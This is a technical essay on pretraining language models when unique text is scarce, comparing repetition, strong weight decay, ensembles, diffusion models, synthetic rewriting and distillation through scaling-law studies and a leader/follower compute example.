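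The effect of repetition also depends on the order of the repeats and the type of text, so no single number of epochs is safe for every dataset. Going over each part of the text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Training for 16 epochs did much more harm with code than with books. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that repeated mathematical text can largely replace fresh mathematical text, while Wikipedia text loses much of its value after more than two passes.

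### A stock of 0.5 billion tokens

Chai and Xiong combined their cost formula with a Chinchilla fit to the single-epoch runs to find the best model for each compute budget when the amount of unique text is fixed. At this recipe's ratio of 25 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal model trained for one epoch on 0.5 billion unique tokens would have about 20 million parameters and take 6 × 10^16 FLOP to train.

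With more compute, the best choice is at first to increase parameters and epochs together, each roughly as the square root of compute. The predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs:

6 × (1.64 × 10^8) × (5.3 × 0.5 × 10^9) ≈ 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP

That is about 43 times the compute of the single-epoch model. Beyond this point, every way of spending more compute within the range they tested raises the loss. At the minimum, neither a slightly larger model nor slightly more training helps. With p for the exponent 1.07, this means

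αA/N^α = p·ΔL

βB/D^β = p·ΔL·R/(R − 1)

With fresh text, the two left-hand sides are equal at the compute-optimal split. Here the second is 23 per cent larger, because R/(R − 1) is 1.23 at 5.3 epochs. Extra epochs have to lower the loss more than extra parameters do, so the best model is larger relative to its training tokens, with 16 tokens per parameter instead of 25.

The lowest point moves as the stock of text grows:

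| Unique tokens | Parameters | Epochs | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 164 million | 5.3 | 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP |
| 1 billion | 297 million | 5.6 | 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP |
| 1.5 billion | 361 million | 6.1 | 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP |

Doubling the text from 0.5 billion to 1 billion tokens lets a developer make good use of almost four times the compute. The last row is less certain because the largest model in the grid had 361 million parameters.

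These minima come from a fitted surface, apply to a recipe without weight decay, and exclude models trained on fewer than five tokens per parameter. With the same amount of unique text, Lovelace and colleagues were still getting better models at 2 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly eight times the compute of the minimum at 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Their best model at that compute had 2.2 billion parameters and only 0.7 training tokens per parameter. So the minimum marks where one recipe stops improving within one range of models, and a developer can benefit from more compute by training a much larger model for fewer epochs.

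### Do larger models tolerate fewer epochs?

Most published results on repeated text are consistent with each other, but they seem contradictory because the experiments held different things constant.

When the amount of unique text is fixed, larger models do best with fewer passes over it. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same 1 billion tokens, and the best number of passes fell from 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found the same pattern with 100 million tokens of mathematical text mixed with general web text. A 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes over the mathematical text than with 8, but at 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 nats lower than 16 did, with half as many training tokens.

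If the text grows in proportion to the model, the effect nearly disappears. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong found the best number of epochs on web text to be about four at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On code it fell slightly with model size, from 3.1 to 2.5. In another test, they fixed training tokens at 20 per parameter and took half of them from a subset that they repeated eight times. The harm from repetition was a third lower at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million on web text, and a fifth lower on code.

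All these results follow from z = (R − 1)·N/U. For a given number of epochs, z grows with model size if U is fixed, but falls only slightly if U/N is fixed, because the embedding table makes up a smaller share of a larger model. A developer that moves to a larger model therefore needs to cut its epochs only if it can't also find more text.

The best number of repeats also changes when scarce text is mixed with other text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on small datasets, such as German text, mixed with plenty of general text. The best number of passes over the scarce text reached 15 to 20, because the rest of the training text was always new. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss.

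Studies still disagree about the ceiling R*. Muennighoff and colleagues use a constant of 15 for any model. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) also discount repeated text, but they let R* vary. In their fit, it falls as either model size or the number of unique tokens per parameter increases. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition would add the equivalent of about four more copies of the text for a model with 600 million parameters, the largest they trained, and about two for one with 3 billion.

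Qin and colleagues find that repeated tokens lose value as tokens per parameter rise, while Chai and Xiong find that they gain value. What each study kept constant can't explain the disagreement, because at a given number of epochs the two measures of tokens per parameter rise together. Chai and Xiong suspect Qin and colleagues' method, which infers the value of repeats from a fitted law, where an error of a few thousandths in the loss can change the inferred value a lot. When Chai and Xiong applied this method to their own runs, the trend disappeared. But the studies also differ in weight decay, which Qin and colleagues tuned and Chai and Xiong did not use, so it is too early to say that either result is wrong.

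### Larger models or more epochs?

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that extra compute should go slightly more to epochs than to parameters. Lovelace and colleagues concluded that, beyond some budget, it should go to larger models trained for fewer epochs. Chai and Xiong split it about equally between epochs and parameters.

Part of the disagreement comes from poorly fitting coefficients. Muennighoff and colleagues took their basic Chinchilla coefficients from another group's runs, and Lovelace and colleagues show that these coefficients explain only 71 per cent of the variance in the single-epoch losses. Coefficients fitted to Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs explain 99 per cent. With the refitted coefficients, the effective-data formula also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

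Still, Muennighoff and colleagues had tested their advice at a larger scale than Lovelace and colleagues did. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, they got a lower loss by training a model with 27 per cent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla choice for more epochs.

The two tests differ in how much compute they use relative to the text, which helps to reconcile their results. In Muennighoff and colleagues' test, C/(6U²) is 2.5, and the penalty term z is about 2.1 for the larger model and 2.2 for the smaller one. Overfitting therefore differs little between the models, and the result mostly reflects which ratio of tokens to parameters suited that recipe. In Lovelace and colleagues' test at 2 × 10^19 FLOP, C/(6U²) is 13, and z falls from about 12.6 for the Chinchilla choice to 8.8 for their own, so a larger model avoids a lot of overfitting. At Chai and Xiong's minimum for 0.5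 billion tokens, C/(6U²) is only 1.7, which fits their finding that parameters and epochs should grow together. A developer with moderately more compute than its text can use should increase both parameters and epochs, and one with far more should mainly increase model size.

Whether a model can be too large for its text, however long its developer trains it, is less clear. The law in *Practical Scaling Laws* has an overfitting term, c·N^γ/U^δ, that doesn't depend on the number of epochs. Under that law, each dataset has a model size beyond which the best achievable loss gets worse, even with unlimited compute. Xu and colleagues found no such limit when they tuned the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight decay separately for each size and dataset. They trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, and propose

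L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Larger models always do better under this law and gain more from extra text than smaller ones. The law fits the 20 combinations of model size and amount of text to within about 0.008 nats, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla form. The turning point may therefore come from particular training recipes rather than from the text itself.

### One curve for each stock of text

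Even if larger models always help, a fixed stock of text limits how low the loss can go. In Xu and colleagues' fit, an infinitely large model would reach 3.31 nats with 100 million unique tokens and 2.83 with 400 million. The frontier curve assumes unlimited text, so its only lower limit is E. For any fixed stock, the lowest loss at each compute budget follows the frontier until the text runs out, then bends above it and may eventually rise. More unique text moves the bend to a larger budget.

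The bend is easiest to calculate for a developer that never repeats text and spends all extra compute on a larger model. Its loss approaches E + B/U^β. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the frontier reaches that loss at

(1 + β/α)^(1/γ) ≈ 56

times the compute at which the text was just sufficient. Villalobos and colleagues similarly estimate that larger models could add up to about two orders of magnitude to the useful compute before progress stalls.

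A developer that fits a curve to small runs can miss the bend. Liu and colleagues trained models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on mixtures that repeated the best text most, and fitted an ordinary curve of loss against compute. The curve predicted lower losses for larger models than they reached. Their law, which accounts for repetition and text quality, predicted losses to within 1 per cent for models with up to 7 billion parameters.

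Suppose the follower with 10^25 FLOP and the leader with 10^26 both have 5.3 trillion unique tokens. The follower's compute-optimal run needs exactly that many, so it stays on the frontier curve. The leader's compute-optimal run needs 16.4 trillion, so the leader has to train on the same text about three times or train a larger model on fewer tokens.

If the leader avoids repetition, it can train a model with 3.1 trillion parameters on 1.7 tokens per parameter. That is about a tenth of the optimal ratio, and the leader's equivalent compute is 64 per cent of what it used. If it instead keeps to the 1.02 trillion parameters that would be optimal with fresh text and trains for 3.1 epochs, z is 0.40. The result then depends on which study's penalty applies:

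| Leader's run | Added loss from repetition | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch, 3.1 trillion parameters | None | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3.1 epochs, P fitted to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs | 0.001 nats | 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3.1 epochs, P from Lovelace and colleagues' runs | 0.009 nats | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3.1 epochs, Chai and Xiong's cost formula | 0.021 nats | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

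The leader would choose whichever option is better, so its lead in equivalent compute shrinks from tenfold to between sixfold and ninefold. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the repetition studies, whose largest model had 8.7 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the leader's. Chai and Xiong's largest had 2 billion. The single-epoch estimate also relies on the additive Chinchilla law. If model size and data are coupled, the penalty for such an unbalanced run would probably be larger.

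The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. With the same text, the leader's C/(6U²) is ten times the follower's, whatever the value of P. If both compute budgets grow four- to fivefold a year and the amount of text stays fixed, the follower reaches the same limit about a year and a half after the leader.

Overtraining makes both the leader and the follower reach the data limit sooner. At seven times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the leader needs 43 trillion tokens and the follower needs 14 trillion. If each had 33 trillion unique tokens, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed in training, only the leader would have to repeat any. If the leader could buy or license text that the follower lacks, its curve would bend later.

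## Can spare compute make up for scarce data?

Spare compute can make up for some missing text, but only in large amounts. In the best-controlled experiments, researchers had 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. One well-regularised model reached a loss that would normally take twice as much text, and averaging five models reached a loss that would take nearly four times as much. The five models used about ten thousand times the compute of one compute-optimal pass over the same text. Developers with trillions of tokens are far less short of text, and the most promising method for them is rewriting text with a small model, which takes less compute.

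### Strong weight decay

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much text suits a model with 10 million parameters, but they trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion. With standard settings, the extra compute soon made results worse. Too many epochs raised the loss, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one even at its own best number of epochs. The lowest loss with these settings was 3.75 nats.

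The remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step:

new value = (1 − learning rate × weight decay) × old value + correction from the data

Weight decay steadily shrinks a model's parameters, but a pattern that occurs throughout the text keeps pushing its parameters back up. A pattern that occurs in a single passage is reinforced only once per epoch and fades in between. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for their two largest. At those two models' peak learning rate of 0.001, a parameter that is no longer reinforced halves in about 220 steps with a weight decay of 3.2, compared with 6,900 steps at 0.1.

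Once they had tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs for each size, every increase in size lowered the loss, roughly as

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. Each doubling of the model about halves the excess over 3.43, which is the estimated limit for one ever-larger model trained on this text. Theory for simpler regression problems predicts the same behaviour: a model with far more parameters than data can get worse as it grows, but the problem disappears if researchers tune the regularisation at every size.

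Strong weight decay hurts training when text is plentiful. In Lovelace and colleagues' runs, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient by about 70 per cent but increased the loss of single-epoch training at every compute budget. The two settings performed equally well at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP with 250 million unique tokens and at about 10^19 FLOP with 500 million. At three times those budgets, the stronger decay lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3 with 250 million tokens and from 18.2 to 16.6 with 500 million.

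The ratio C/(6U²), used earlier to measure how far compute has outgrown the supply of text, is similar at both break-even points, at about 8.5 and 6.7. For the leader in the running example, with 10^26 FLOP and 5.3 trillion unique tokens, it is 0.6. If the same threshold holds at that scale, the leader would need 11 to 14 times as much compute before a weight decay of 1.0 helped. A smaller increase in weight decay might help with less compute, since Lovelace and colleagues find that the best value rises gradually with compute.

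### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues got further by training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions. The members of such an ensemble differ only in their random starting values and the order of the data. If model k gives a token the probability p_k, the ensemble of K models gives it

p = (p_1·p_2·…·p_K)^(1/K)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1. Taking negative logarithms and averaging over the text gives

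ensemble loss = average loss of the members + average of log Z

Z equals 1 when all members agree and is smaller when they disagree, so log Z is never positive. An ensemble's loss is therefore never higher than the average loss of its members, and its advantage equals the amount by which they disagree. The members may disagree because text often contains several clues to the next token, and a single model tends to learn only some of them.

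The best training settings for members of an ensemble differ from the best settings for a single model. Doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay made each member overfit more, but lowered the estimated loss limit for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27.

| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 |
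| Strong weight decay, estimated limit for one ever-larger model | 3.43 |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models, estimated limit | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Ever more and ever-larger models, estimated limit | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three models was enough to beat a loss of 3.43. But as more 150-million-parameter models were added to an ensemble, its loss approached a worse limit than that of a single model made ever larger, so averaging beats enlarging one model only when each member is already large for its training text. The 150-million-parameter models had 0.75 parameters per unique token, while the leader's compute-optimal model would have about 0.2.

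Kim and colleagues measured these gains by estimating how much more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. Matching the limit of 3.17 would take 5.17 times as much text, but that limit is extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The gains from the models they actually trained were smaller, equivalent to 3.75 times as much text for five 1.4-billion-parameter models and 2.09 times for one.

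The estimate of a fivefold saving held up at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The laws fitted to these four points have nearly the same exponent and floor for every method, which would make the saving a constant factor at any scale. But four points, most of them extrapolated, are weak evidence for a claim about trillions of tokens.

Training five 1.4-billion-parameter models for the 16 epochs in the ensemble recipe takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, while a compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens takes 1.2 × 10^16. With enough fresh text, the larger budget would have trained a model with a billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens. The ensemble made 200 million tokens as useful as 750 million, so it made up for only a small part of the data shortage.

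### Compressing the ensemble

An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much compute to run as a single model of the same size. Distillation removes most of that compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model, the student, on a mixture of this text and the original data. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the student's was 3.36, while the best ordinary model of that size had reached 3.57. The student kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain at an eighth of its size.

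Even when the teacher was a single 300-million-parameter model, a student of the same size, trained from new random weights, reached a loss of about 3.43, as good as the limit for one ever-larger model. This method adds no new information. The most likely explanation is that the student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start, like a small ensemble. A later experiment supports this explanation, since averaging many such students gave the same limit as averaging many ordinary models, to within 0.01 nats.

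These methods also helped when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2 for one model trained on all 73 billion. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But the 73-billion-token run used the original settings, and reducing the batch size alone had raised the score of the 4-billion-token run from 30.6 to 34.5. A better-tuned run on the full text might well have scored higher than the eight models.

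### Masking and diffusion models

Xu and colleagues added a second form of regularisation to strong weight decay. At each step, their model predicts the next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with a random share of the tokens hidden. A model that has memorised a passage can often identify it from a few unusual words. When some of those words are hidden, the model has to use patterns that also occur in other text.

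With 100 million unique tokens, masking lowered the loss by 0.006 nats for a 72-million-parameter model and by 0.03 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter one. Xu and colleagues estimate that at 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. It roughly doubles the compute for each step.

The idea of masking comes from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in blanks instead of predicting the next token. In training, they hide a random share of the tokens and predict them from the text on both sides. The hidden tokens change every time, so each pass over the same text gives the model a different prediction task.

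Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary autoregressive ones on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. The diffusion models benefited from repeated text nearly as much as from fresh text for about 100 epochs, and the autoregressive models for about four. With 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 epochs, and the best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50.

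But both kinds of model used a weight decay of 0.1. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens:

| | Weight decay 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Most of the diffusion model's advantage had come from comparing it with a poorly regularised ordinary model. The last column doesn't prove that the ordinary model is better, because the measured loss of a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It traces the gain mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and finds that ordinary models do as well or better with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried hiding tokens in ordinary models without success,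 but they hadn't used strong weight decay.

Diffusion models also overfit eventually. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found in more than 21,000 runs that loss first falls and then rises with the number of epochs. The paper predicts that a 10-billion-parameter model could train on a trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before its loss starts to rise. When trained for a single epoch, though, diffusion models need two to five times as much text as ordinary models at the same compute.

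Diffusion models are a poor choice unless text is extremely scarce. According to Prabhudesai and colleagues' fit, the compute at which they overtake ordinary language models grows as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique training tokens. That threshold is about 5 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million tokens, and would be about 9 × 10^29 FLOP for 5.3 trillion, or 9,000 times the leader's budget. The second figure is an enormous extrapolation, and the comparison behind it favours diffusion.

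### Rewriting text with a developer's own model

Another way to use spare compute is to have a model rewrite existing documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers, and to train on the new versions along with the originals. If the developer trained the rewriting model on the same text, any gain comes from the developer's own data and compute. But if another company trained the rewriting model, the new versions can also include what it learned from text the developer never had.

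Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested both cases and counted the compute spent on rewriting. If a share w of the training tokens is rewritten text, and the rewriting model has N_r parameters, then

C = 6ND + 4N_r·w·D

The rewriter uses 2N_r operations to read each token and 2N_r to write one. If it is as large as the model being trained, a rewritten token takes 10N operations in total, compared with 6N for an original one.

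For the developer's own case, the researchers trained a rewriter for one epoch on 5 billion tokens of educational web text. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original text and its rewrites. Models trained only on the original text began to overfit after about three epochs. The best mixtures reached a lower loss than the best run on original text at every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13 per cent with enough compute for three epochs to 71 per cent with enough for 24.

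In a related method, a model writes new documents based on connections between existing ones. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a form of regularisation. The new documents add no new information, but they state the connections explicitly, so the next model learns them more easily.

Roberts and colleagues' result has three weak points. Their rewriter depended partly on an outside model, GLM-5.2, which rewrote the 1,000 documents they used to teach it to follow instructions. They also left out the compute for training the rewriter, which would add one epoch's worth to every budget. Finally, their models overfitted after three epochs, whereas Kim and colleagues trained strongly regularised models, which were much larger relative to their training text, for 8 to 16 epochs. Better regularisation might therefore shrink the advantage of rewriting.

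Not all synthetic data beats repetition. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested training on synthetic data before natural text. This extra phase could help when its compute wasn't counted against the training budget. At equal compute, repeating 100 million tokens of natural text beat every synthetic curriculum tested.

### Text from an outside model

The largest reported gains come from outside models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study of over 1,000 models, found that when data was plentiful, training on one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on natural text alone. The rephrasing model had 7 billion parameters, and the models being trained had at most 3 billion. The natural text was unfiltered, so rephrasing also cleaned it up, and the speed-up doesn't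 include the compute used for rephrasing.

The same study found that training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on natural text. Training on invented textbook chapters alone gave a notably higher loss, and mixtures containing them showed signs of model collapse, the decline that theory predicts when models learn from other models' output. Among the models being trained, larger ones tolerated a smaller share of synthetic text.

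In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens, this time using Llama 3.1 8B as the rewriter. With 32 rewrites of each document, the loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, which would otherwise have required 1.48 times as much text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised that figure to 1.64, and inserting explanations between its parts raised it to 1.80. These gains added to those from ensembles, unlike the gains from self-distillation.

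Llama 3, the rewriter, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the student's 200 million. Kim and colleagues argue that this extra data doesn't explain the whole gain, because a student five times larger benefited even more. That is a fair argument against simple imitation, but it doesn't show that a rewriter trained on only 200 million tokens would have worked.

Rewritten text can bring in knowledge from the rewriting model's own training data, as Roberts and colleagues' largest run shows. They used 10^22 FLOP to train a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture containing 32 per cent text rewritten by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Average loss on 16 sets of text was 0.98 bits per byte, compared with 1.06 after training on natural text alone. A third of this improvement came from a single set of programming code, which SmolLM2's training data had covered much better than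 the natural text did. On two sets of ordinary web pages, rewriting made almost no difference.

Qin and colleagues predict that paraphrases stop helping at about 7 billion parameters, based on a law they fitted to much smaller models. The 22-billion-parameter model in this run did benefit from paraphrases, but it had plenty of natural text and used them in place of some of it. Nobody has yet tested a model of this size under the condition Qin and colleagues studied, where paraphrases are added after natural text has run out.

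### The effect on the leader's advantage

By definition, no one has a stronger model than the leader, so the leader can't use one to rewrite its training data. Only the results with rewriters built in-house apply to it directly, while a follower can use either kind of rewriter.

In the running example, the follower has enough text, so these methods would help it little yet, and strong weight decay would probably hurt it. The leader is short of text, which cuts its lead in equivalent compute to between sixfold and ninefold. A method that fully made up for the shortage would restore the lead to tenfold.

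Rewriting is the only one of these methods that would clearly fit within the leader's compute budget at that scale. To write the missing 11.1 trillion tokens, a model the size of its trillion-parameter flagship would use 45 per cent of the 10^26 FLOP budget, while a model with 8 billion parameters would use 0.4 per cent. Kang and colleagues found that larger rewriters were not necessarily better than ones of about 8 billion parameters, but the models they trained on the rewrites were small. It is unknown whether rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter model would be as useful as fresh text for training a model 130 times its size.

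An advantage in methods is harder to keep than an advantage in chips. Finding good settings takes a lot of compute. Qin and colleagues used over 250,000 Nvidia H100 hours to study just two methods on small models. But Kim and colleagues published their code and all their runs, so other labs can skip most of the search.

If both developers adopt a method that doubles the value of their text, each can train with about four times as much compute before running short of text, since the need for text grows roughly as the square root of compute. At current growth rates, that postpones the shortage by about a year. The delay helps the leader, because a shared shortage narrows the gap between them.

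No controlled test of these methods is near frontier scale. The largest rewriting run used a thousandth of the follower's 10^25 FLOP, and the experiments with ensembles and masking were even smaller. Ni and colleagues describe LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained with 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, as competitive with leading open models, but that run didn't test heavy repetition. Developers already use synthetic text in large runs, and Kim and colleagues' 2026 study lists Kimi K2, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as an example. Without a matching run on natural text alone, we can't tell from Kimi K2's loss how much the synthetic text contributed.

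## How far can a follower get by learning from a stronger model?

A follower that trains on a stronger model's outputs can probably match a developer with several times its compute, but probably not one with ten times as much. This estimate rests on thin evidence, mostly benchmark scores. The evidence on loss is better but narrower, and comes from controlled experiments in which small models learned from a teacher's full probabilities. The teacher helped only up to a certain amount of training, and it saved compute only if it already existed or had other uses. A follower that learns from a rival's model meets this condition for saving compute because the rival has already trained the teacher.

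### What a teacher's probabilities add

In ordinary training, a model sees a stretch of text and the one token that came next. Distillation in the strict sense replaces that token with the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. If the student gives token v the probability q(v) and the teacher gives it p_T(v), the losses at one position in the text are

ordinary loss = −log q(next token)

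distillation loss = −Σ p_T(v)·log q(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary.

Suppose the words "she poured herself a cup of" are followed by "tea" half the time and "coffee" 35 per cent of the time. Each occurrence in the training text shows only one continuation. Estimating the probability of "coffee" to within about 5 percentage points would take about 90 occurrences, and most passages of this length occur only once. A good teacher provides probabilities for all the possible next words at a single occurrence, including those that would have been nearly right.

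Training changes the student's score for each token in proportion to the difference between the student's probability, q(v), and a target. With plain text, the target is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the rest. Averaged over many occurrences, these targets equal the true frequencies, but each one is very noisy. The teacher's target, p_T(v), has hardly any noise, but it is wrong wherever the teacher is wrong. A teacher should therefore help most when the student trains on little text, because with enough text the noise averages out while the teacher's mistakes remain.

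This is only one explanation. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) list several others, such as a regularising effect, and note that researchers haven't agreed on any.

### A scaling law for students

Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, ran what they believe is the largest controlled study of distillation. Their student and teacher models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Teachers and students trained on different parts of the dataset, and each student learned only from its teacher's probabilities.

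One set of runs used six teachers trained at about 20 tokens per parameter and varied the students' size and training tokens. Another used four fixed students and varied the teachers' size and training tokens. In the second set, a teacher's size and training affected the student only through the loss the teacher reached. A small, overtrained teacher is therefore as useful as a large one with the same loss, and it takes less compute to run.

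The law they fitted is

L_S = L_T + w·(A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^k

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher on real text, N_S is the student's size, and D_S is the number of tokens it learns from. The bracket has the same coupled form that Videau and colleagues proposed for ordinary training, but with its own coefficients. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, and in the limit the student's loss equals the teacher's. The teacher's loss replaces E, the loss floor in the Chinchilla law.

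The factor w measures how hard the teacher is to imitate:

w = L_T^(−c₀)·[1 + (L_T/(d·L_alone))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

L_alone is the loss the student would reach if trained on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The behaviour of w changes when the ratio L_T/L_alone is near the constant d, and f sets how abrupt the change is. If the teacher is so weak that the ratio is far above d, w is small and the student copies the teacher almost perfectly. When the ratio is far below d, w grows as L_T^(−c₀) as the teacher improves.

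The law predicts losses to within about 1 per cent, even for models stronger than those used in the fit. But a 1 per cent error on a loss of 2.3 nats is 0.023 nats, more than two thirds of the gap between the follower and the leader in the running example. Some students also beat their teachers. The formula can't reproduce this because all its coefficients are positive, so L_S always exceeds L_T.

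### When a stronger teacher makes a weaker student

As the teacher improved, the students at first improved too, then stopped improving, and eventually got worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The mismatch between the teacher's and the student's probabilities grew each time the teacher improved, so past some point the student lost more from imitating poorly than it gained from having a better teacher.

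The law shows where this happens. Let g be the student's excess loss over its teacher, L_S − L_T. If L_T falls by 1 per cent, g rises by e per cent, where

e = c₀ + c₁·x/(1 + x), with x = (L_T/(d·L_alone))^(1/f)

The student gains 1 per cent of L_T and loses e per cent of g. A better teacher therefore helps only as long as

L_T > e·g

For a teacher with a loss of 2.2 nats and a student whose loss is 0.2 nats higher, the condition holds if e is below 11. A student that is larger or trains longer has a smaller g and can use a better teacher. Busbridge and colleagues find that the best teacher's loss falls as a power law as the student gets larger.

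In this law, the capacity gap depends on how well each model has learned, which depends on training as well as size. Earlier work had attributed the gap to a difference in size, but two models of the same size can show it if one has trained for much longer. A follower training a small model may do better with a weaker teacher than with the best available one, at least when it trains the student on the teacher's full probabilities.

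### Four ways to count the teacher's cost

Training a student takes about 6N_S·D_S operations. Running the teacher over the same text to get its probabilities takes another 2N_T·D_S, and training the teacher in the first place takes 6N_T·D_T. Busbridge and colleagues consider four cases, depending on whether the developer has to count the second cost, the third, both or neither. (They use a more exact count than 6ND, because attention takes a significant share of the compute in small models.)

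The running example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the follower distils the leader's model, with 1.02 trillion parameters, into its own compute-optimal model, with 312 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion training tokens:

| What the developer counts | When this applies | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Student training only | Someone else has trained the teacher and supplied its probabilities | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
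| Student training and running the teacher | The teacher exists, but the developer has to run it | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Student training and teacher training | The developer trains a teacher and reuses its stored probabilities for many students | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| All three | The developer trains a teacher for a single student | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

The same student can thus appear to cost 10^25 FLOP or twelve times as much.

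When the compute budget has to cover training the teacher, the best student always has a higher loss than a model of the same size trained without a teacher using the whole budget. Busbridge and colleagues say this is unsurprising, since otherwise training indirectly through another model would beat training directly for the goal. A developer that has no teacher and wants a single model is therefore better off without distillation. Training a teacher can be worthwhile if the developer also sells access to it or distils it into a family of models.

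If the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a compute budget that rises with the size of the student. Beyond that budget, ordinary training is at least as good, even if the teacher requires no compute. With unlimited text, ordinary training can reach the best solution the student's size allows, while distillation can reach it only with exactly the right teacher.

This may help explain why developers report different results. According to Busbridge and colleagues, distillation during pretraining improved Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's models, while another group found in 2024 that distillation made its models worse. Heavily overtrained small models are the most likely to have trained past the point where a teacher helps.

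### What the follower's own compute leaves out

A follower can learn from a rival's model without supplying the compute that trained it. Suppose that, with the leader's help, the follower's 10^25 FLOP run ends halfway between its own frontier loss and the leader's. Its equivalent compute is then 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The follower's accounts would not include the 10^26 FLOP that the leader used to train the teacher, so an observer might credit better algorithms for a loss well below the frontier curve.

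Dollar costs have the same problem. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out data taken from American models. But 4 billion tokens of such data would cost only $60,000 at the $15 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If DeepSeek's model depended heavily on that data, the main cost left out is a share of what its rivals spent training their own models.

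### Text without probabilities

A follower can compute full probabilities from any teacher whose weights it can download, but the strongest models are closed, and their developers usually return only the text of an answer. Each token in that text is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the student learns from data with the same kind of noise as ordinary text and still picks up the teacher's mistakes. Busbridge and colleagues' law doesn't cover this case, because their students were trained on the teacher's probabilities at every position.

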